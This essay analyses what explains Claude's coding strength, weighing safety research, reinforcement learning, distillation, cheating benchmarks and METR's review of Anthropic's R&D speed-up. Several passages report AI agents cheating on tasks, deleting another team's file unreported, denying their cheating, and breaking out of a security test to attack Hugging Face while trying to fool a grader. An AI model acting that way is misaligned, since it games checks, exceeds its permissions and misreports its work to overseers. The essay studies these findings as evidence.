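In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of its skill at attacking computer systems. Two months later, the company released Fable 5, which Thompson describes as a version of Mythos with safeguards added.

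During that delay, the best generally available Claude model was Opus 4.7, about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index. Fable 5 later matched GPT-5.5 Pro. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, caution about safety kept Anthropic from ranking near the top for roughly two months. Anyone comparing products in May would have seen a weaker Claude because of that caution.

The delay may not have slowed Anthropic's own research, since it could keep using the model internally. A company that holds back its best coding model also keeps some of the speedup from AI tools to itself. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of informed guesses from early April, estimates that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were working about 1.6 times as fast with AI tools as without them, with the larger benefit at Anthropic.

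Soon after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, apparently because it had learned of a way around the safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. This interruption is hard to blame on Anthropic's caution, because it followed a government order. A company that had said less about its model's dangers might have attracted less attention from officials, but that is a guess.

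Claude's refusals of harmless requests probably hurt its coding only slightly outside security work. Anthropic also removes some scientific papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, which is unlikely to make it a worse programmer.

### Safety research or a reputation for it

Suppose Anthropic's safety research had failed but customers and employees had believed in it anyway. Any benefit to Claude's coding that would still have occurred is due to the company's reputation for safety, not to the research itself.

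Without the research, some of the trust would have been lost. Kahn writes that independent benchmarks support the view that Claude is more secure, and credits part of its performance to constitutional AI, which came out of Anthropic's research. If a bank chose Claude after testing how easily its staff could make the model misbehave, research helped to win the contract. Employees who joined for the mission are a weaker case, because they were responding more to Anthropic's aims than to its findings. The licence to compete that Thompson describes depends on a belief that would have the same effect even if it were false.

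Even the bank's contract improves Claude's coding only by bringing in money. A dollar from a cautious bank buys as much training as a dollar from Amazon, which has committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. So these indirect routes should add little to the credit for safety research, though they may add something to the credit for Anthropic's reputation for safety. The distinction matters to a rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic, because it could adopt every published safety method and still not gain that reputation.

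### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's shift to coding is the closest thing to an experiment on commercial focus. The company had spread its efforts widely, reportedly running about 300 internal projects at one point. Celia dates the shift to March 2026, when OpenAI cut side projects, including its video generator Sora, and made coding its first priority. Within about six months, GPT-6 Astra was impressing users while Anthropic was going through a difficult period.

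One would expect that if focus were an important cause. But OpenAI had come close before it refocused. In November 2025, its GPT-5.1 Codex narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some software benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 beat it on some coding tasks, until Claude Opus 4.5 returned Anthropic to the top of most leaderboards. A year later, after months of putting coding first, OpenAI still trailed on software engineering. Focus may take longer to produce results, or Anthropic may have other advantages.

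OpenAI and Google both do alignment research, so neither can serve as an example of a company without it. Google's DeepMind laboratory has a long record of safety papers and access to far more computing power than Anthropic, but *My picture of the present in AI* judged Google's models in April 2026 to be substantially worse at coding and at agent work in general. Neither publishing safety research nor having money is therefore enough to produce a lead in coding. The explanation from reinforcement learning fits Google's case better, because the analysts estimate that Google put little computing into Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training.

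xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has published much less safety research than the other three. It would be a useful comparison if it resembled them in other ways, but it is younger and has followed a different business strategy. Any gap between Grok and Claude in coding could come from those differences.

### Chinese models and training on a rival's outputs

Chinese companies look like a better test, because several release strong coding models for anyone to download and most have published less on safety than Anthropic. In Liu and Han's comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about half of the 45 hard software tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved about four fifths. DeepSeek's result is respectable given that the name "Flash" suggests a small, fast model. A sceptic could argue that a company can match most of Claude's coding ability without Anthropic's safety research.

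Some of these models may have learned from Claude, which complicates the comparison. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, records its steps and answers, and trains a new model to imitate them. With coding tasks, the developer can first run the tests and discard the attempts that failed. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's skill, whatever produced that skill. Thompson says this normally happens to the leading American models, which are distilled into open models, "primarily from China", and become cheap commodities.

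Suppose Claude solves 80% of a set of tasks and a Chinese model solves 60%, but the Chinese model would have solved only 45% without Claude's outputs. The visible gap is 20 points, but it would have been 35 if the Chinese company had worked independently. Using the 20-point gap to estimate the value of Anthropic's methods would undervalue all of them, including safety research.

Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't know which models trained on Claude's answers or how much those models gained from it. Such copying doesn't seem essential, since Golubev and colleagues got their large coding gains without examples from any stronger model.

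Published research is also a poor guide to how much work a company has done. Xiaomi's defences against cheating were among the most elaborate yet described, but anyone judging by the number of safety papers would have missed them until October 2026.

### Cheating rates beside coding scores

If work against cheating were the main source of coding strength, the companies whose agents cheat least should have the best coding models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough check. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

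The table lists these rates next to the FrontierCode 2.0 scores that Anthropic published in November. Only the Claude row uses the same model for both.

| Company | Cheating rate (Gray Swan) | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 42.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 41.1% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
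| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | no score in this comparison |

Among the leading companies, cheating less doesn't go with coding better, since the company with the lowest cheating rate doesn't have the best coding score. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the OpenAI model in the last column, but Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering too.

The differences at the top are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, and Gray Swan's range for it is 1.2% to 7.8%, just below Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. The gap to Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

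An earlier test put the companies in a different order. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models that had attempted security tasks, and counted as cheating such things as searching online for the solution or attacking systems outside the task. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
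| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Each OpenAI model's cheating rate comes from 475 runs. If the Claude rates do too, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors and probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

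The tasks and models differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates can't show how much OpenAI improved in between, but they do show that a company's place in such a ranking can change. OpenAI had a strong reason to work on the problem, because in July its agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the grader. A public failure can push a company to reduce cheating whether or not it considers the work safety research.

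Cheating rates vary as much within companies as between them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, almost eight times the rate for Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Users disliked Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's general index, so in this case lower cheating came with higher ability. But Fable 5.2 has the same cheating rate as Opus 5.5 and does much better on the Remote Labor Index, so models that cheat equally often can still differ in ability.

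The open models did worse than the leading closed ones, with rates from 16.6% to 44.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot among the open models' makers. If the Chinese models did learn from Claude, they don't seem to have picked up its restraint along with its skill. Their developers' own reinforcement learning may have brought the cheating back, or the developers may have copied less than Thompson supposes.

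The Security Institute thinks that cheating depends heavily on training methods, including alignment training, and not just on how capable the model is. A low cheating rate is therefore some evidence of good alignment work, but it is poor evidence of coding ability, since a model that never cheats may still fail its tasks.

### Why so few companies can't settle it

Suppose that coding strength depended on only two things, safety research and coding RL. Anthropic has 2 units more of the first than a rival and 3 units more of the second, and it leads by 6 points. If each unit of safety research adds s points and each unit of coding RL adds r, then:

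2s + 3r = 6

Safety research explains the whole lead if s = 3 and r = 0, and none of it if s = 0 and r = 2. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, as do infinitely many combinations in between. A third company with a different mix would provide a second equation, which would determine s and r if nothing else differed between the companies and luck played no part.

The five proposed causes, plus whatever all the companies have in common, make six unknowns. Solving for them would take at least six companies, even if the scores had no errors. Testing more models doesn't help much, because models from one company share staff, data and methods. Gray Swan has published 78 model reports, but they cover far fewer developers.

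A small group also makes coincidences likely. The table of coding scores has three companies, which can stand in six possible orders. Any one cause has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the coding order by luck. If the five causes are unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one of them matches is:

1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 60%

It falls to 19% with four companies and below 1% with six. In reality, the causes are related. Anthropic chose business customers, built Claude Code, bought coding tasks and kept up its safety research at the same time, so a ranking that seems to support one cause may support several.

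Changes over time are more useful than rankings, because much of what makes a company unusual stays the same from one year to the next. To measure the effect of OpenAI's change of focus in March 2026, one would take the improvement in its coding after that date and subtract the improvement at a company that changed nothing:

effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (rival after − rival before)

This works only if the two companies would otherwise have improved at the same rate, and Anthropic is a doubtful choice of rival because its own training was changing quickly. The available scores also can't be subtracted from each other meaningfully, because METR's February figures compare the lengths of tasks and FrontierCode's November figures compare success rates. Someone would have to run the older and newer models of both companies on the same tasks, with the same harness and effort. Even that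 would test OpenAI's change of focus without measuring the effect of safety research.

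## What system cards, staff statements and outside reviews can show

Anthropic's staff know which experiments changed Claude. The public learns some of this from interviews, a stock-market filing, the safety reports that accompany new models, and the few outsiders Anthropic has allowed to examine its records, but in nearly every case the company decided what to leave out.

### System cards

Developers write system cards mainly to show that a model is safe enough to release, so the cards describe its behaviour at length but contain little about what made it capable. The table compares two cards with the report on Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

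| Subject | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Tülu 3 (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of source, no amounts | Types of source, no amounts | Complete post-training data |
| Reinforcement learning | Cheating rates, no number of tasks | A general description | Tasks, code and settings |
| Alignment training | Names of methods | Outline of a new method | Complete data and code |
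| Effect of safety training on coding | Not reported | Not reported | Reported for one stage of training |

The Claude card is more than 100 pages long. Anthropic lists its training data as public web pages, data from other companies, paid contractors' work, data from users who opted in, and text it generated itself. A reader can't tell how much of this was code. Anthropic also names human feedback, constitutional AI and character training as its alignment methods, but not how much it used each one. The card's cheating rates and tests on helpful-only versions come closest to describing coding RL or an ablation.

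OpenAI is just as vague about data and RL, but it mentions a controlled comparison in its card. The company had replaced training that taught models to refuse dangerous requests outright with training that taught them to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. It found that the new method made models safer and more helpful. A better safety method can therefore improve a product, but the comparison didn't concern coding, and it can't show what safety training adds because both versions had it.

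*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with and without safety examples, on a range of skills that included short Python problems. Apart from the safety scores, most scores were about the same in both versions. But the examples mostly taught the model which requests to refuse, and the model was smaller than those that improved with preference training in Anthropic's 2022 experiments. The result makes it less likely that refusal training helps coding, but doesn't show whether other safety methods do.

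Anthropic has presumably run experiments like this on Claude. If they had shown a large coding gain from alignment training, publishing the figure would have been excellent advertising, so its silence counts a little against a large gain. It would also have told rivals what to copy, which is a good reason to keep quiet. Suppose Anthropic would publish a real gain 30% of the time, and would publish a coding ablation only 5% of the time if there were no gain. Someone who began at 50% would then lower their estimate after seeing no publication:

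0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

These probabilities are invented, but any plausible values give a similarly small change. The missing ablations are mainly evidence of commercial secrecy, and we can infer little about Claude from them.

### What Anthropic's staff have credited

Staff can describe causes that a system card omits, but they also have commercial and career interests. A statement deserves more weight if the speaker did the relevant work, had little to gain from the claim, and described a mechanism that others can test.

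| Speaker | Cause credited | Relation to the work | Reason to overstate | Testable for coding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | "Synergies" between safety and business products | Runs the company | Strong | Not as stated |
| Benjamin Mann, July 2025 | Safety and capability work helping each other | Co-founder | Strong | Not from his example |
| Sholto Douglas, May 2025 | RL with clear feedback | Works on RL | Some, since it is his own field | Yes |
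| Boris Cherny, May 2025 | The model, more than Claude Code | Created Claude Code | Little | Yes |
| Jared Kaplan, December 2026 | Better algorithms | Chief science officer | Some, since he was arguing against a rival's proposal | Only in part |

Mann made his case on *Lenny's Podcast* using the example of Claude 3 Opus's personality, which users liked and which he attributed to alignment research by Amanda Askell and others. Askell led the work on Claude's character, so the claim about personality has a solid basis. But the example gives no reason to think the same research made Claude better at fixing bugs.

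Douglas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning had finally begun to work well for language models, and that software suits it because a machine can check the results. If he is right, progress should be fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI similarly cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics. But his explanation doesn't show why Claude would be ahead of other models trained the same way.

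Cherny's statement is probably the most trustworthy of the five, because he had reason to praise his own product and played it down instead. On the *Latent Space* podcast, he described Claude Code as a very thin layer over the model and said the important part was the model itself. The later experiments that ran Claude in other harnesses mostly support him.

Kaplan's post came with data, which makes it more useful than an interview. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* highlights reinforcement learning and "algorithmic progress" from the post, but "algorithmic progress" could include safety work.

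The specific claims credit RL and the model, while the claims that credit safety are general and come from company leaders. This may be partly because interviewers ask RL researchers about RL. Nobody seems to have asked a researcher who had run the test whether a particular safety method raised Claude's coding scores.

Even honest, well-placed people can misjudge causes. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by about 20%. Judging a tool's effect on one's own work should be easier than judging which of a hundred changes improved a model.

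Anthropic's staff have given some very high estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a reported fourfold gain and gives a best guess of about 1.55, meaning that AI helped as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast. It adds that well-informed employees who had thought about the question in detail probably also believed the figure was closer to 1.5 than 4. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, also gave little weight to a staff survey because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

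### The share-offering filing

US law lets investors sue if a company's registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out an important fact. This makes the filing better evidence than an interview, but only for statements specific enough to be false, such as revenue figures. A general commitment to safety is probably too vague to lead to a lawsuit.

On the opening pages of the October 2026 filing, Anthropic connects safety with its legal form and with the trust that elects most of its directors. These passages describe who controls the company, so they aren't evidence of why its models write good code. Anthropic also warned that the information in this preliminary filing "is not complete and may be changed", and the securities regulator had not confirmed its accuracy.

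The filing is more informative about AI speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a warning that the company "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that AI, rather than extra computing power, caused the increase. Anthropic can meet the first requirement by expecting such progress, even before observing it.

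In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, but it based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Lawyers usually prefer too many warnings to too few, since investors sue over risks that a company hid. The passage shows that Anthropic took the speed-up seriously enough to tell investors, but it doesn't measure how much AI had contributed.

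### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has published the most thorough outside look at how Anthropic improves its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

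Anthropic gave METR much of the information needed to study the causes of Claude's coding strength. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each domain, and scores for internal models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

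METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this mainly with Anthropic's capability index, AECI.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
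| AECI under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, the last year brought nearly as much progress as two earlier years. Bot Mutiny offers two possible explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. News coverage tended to omit METR's qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, which sounds like a claim about all kinds of work.

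METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in the rate of progress. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9-point increase, and the rate without AI would be about 1.18, assuming the causes simply add up. If the new rate is actually 1.4, AI contributed 0.32. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

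Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Kaplan later said that most Claude models of 2026 used less compute than outsiders had assumed, which agrees with METR's finding.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

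speed of finding methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute growing as before, labour would have to rise by a factor equal to the square of the improvement, or about four to nine. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But Cotra's calculation starts from METR's doubling and assumes that AI caused most of it, so the similarity isn't independent evidence that AI was the main cause.

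### What the redactions removed

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR was allowed to disclose the fact of the redactions and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can examine much of METR's case for a speed-up, because the AECI figures are public, but they can't do the same for its 80% figure. Cotra writes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, and Mowshowitz says the same of its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore only decide whether to trust METR's judgement on the 80%, knowing that METR is well informed and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

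Reading the redacted evidence might not settle the question either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By Brinsa's account, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded 2. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

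In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording wasn't false, but readers who saw only that version would have gotten a clearer and more reassuring picture than the evidence justified.

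The company's documents still deserve attention. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports until the August one disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic had no duty to reveal. His view depends on the company not having silently left out the worst of it.

### One acceleration or two

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts the explanation. On Epoch's public index, the best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that change came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when one of about the same size appears in the public scores, even without including any internal models.

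Each company seems to have doubled its speed once, at a different time. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original speed, which it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change in 2024, because the agents of that year weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change, about a year later, shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

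Epoch AI's findings provide some support, since they show a 90% acceleration that roughly coincides with reasoning models and a growing emphasis on RL. But Epoch dates the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and METR's task-length data show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October. With so few models, the estimated date of a change can easily be off by months, so any argument that depends on when each company sped up has to allow for that error.

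Anthropic's old rate was roughly 14 AECI points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, it would gain 26.6 points in a year, and the two explanations divide the gain differently:

| Source of the gain | Mostly AI assistance | Only later RL |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at the old rate | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Added by AI assistance | 10.1 | 0 |
| Added by RL and other causes | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| Total | 26.6 | 26.6 |

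The index records only the total, so it is equally consistent with both columns. METR needed other evidence to choose the first column, and Anthropic redacted that evidence.

The shape of the progress curve could in principle help separate a one-time change in training from AI assistance, but the two are hard to distinguish with only one year of data. A one-time change should produce a steady new rate, while AI assistance should make progress keep accelerating as the models improve. Suppose one rate stays at 26.6 points a year and another climbs evenly from 20 to 33.2. Both produce a gain of 26.6 points over the year. Halfway through, the gain is 13.3 points at the steady rate and about 11.7 at the rising one. That gap of 1.6 points is smaller than the usual error on a single model's score.

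Mowshowitz argues that released models alone could suggest Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, but that the recent internal models rule this out. Anthropic's own figures up to April 2026 are consistent with a single jump. They put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, about five months of progress, but Claude Opus 4.7 only 1 point above it. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change in speed, which is also consistent with a faster trend among the internal models.

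A better objection is that Anthropic was already using RL on reasoning well before late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length in February. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic didn't expand this training on a large scale until months later. That is possible, and METR's finding on compute doesn't rule it out, because better tasks and graders can make RL more productive without making total training compute grow faster.

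OpenAI's experience gives nostalgebraist some indirect support. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points to figures OpenAI published in November. Its researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July and, judged naively by the code they produced, their output was eight times as high. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Claude, so if AI assistance nearly doubled Anthropic's progress, one would expect a large effect at OpenAI too, unless the companies use their tools very differently.

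This weakens METR's case only moderately. Even if the supply of computing power limits how many experiments OpenAI can run, AI could still help researchers choose better ones. Lines of code are a poor measure for either side, because some of the extra code does the same work in more lines. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but in METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

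METR and nostalgebraist both think that factors other than AI contributed to the fast progress in late 2025. They disagree mainly about why progress was still fast a year later. METR has seen far more of the relevant evidence, which is a reason to favor its view on that point, but outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence rules out a lasting gain from RL.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's recent rise came largely from catching up with OpenAI in reinforcement learning, whereas if METR is right, Claude's coding strength has become a cause of its own improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. On METR's account, an early advantage in coding would grow over time whatever had produced it. A small contribution from safety research in 2024 could therefore have a larger effect by 2026, but so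 could one from coding data or an early decision to sell to programmers.

### What METR did not ask

METR divided the acceleration between AI and everything else, but safety research could count toward either share. If an alignment researcher uses Claude to repair a faulty grader and the next model learns more from its tasks, both the AI assistance and the safety work contributed to the gain. METR's 80% therefore doesn't limit safety research's share to 20%. The figure also covers only the acceleration, not the ability Claude already had.

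The reviews listed on METR's *Updates* page deal with sabotage, misalignment, automated research and the monitoring of agents. None of the descriptions covers how much safety research contributes to a model's ability. That is understandable, because METR's job is to judge risk, and a capable model is about as dangerous whichever team made it capable.

The access METR had in 2026 would have been a good start on the question. A reviewer could ask RL researchers which changes to graders and environments raised coding scores on hidden tests, then trace who made each change and why. The reviewer could also ask for every experiment that removed an alignment method and measured coding afterwards, including disappointing ones. Anthropic would have an unusually strong reason to redact the answers, since rivals would want a list of the methods that improve coding. As a result, the public might see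 only a single percentage, without the reasons behind it.
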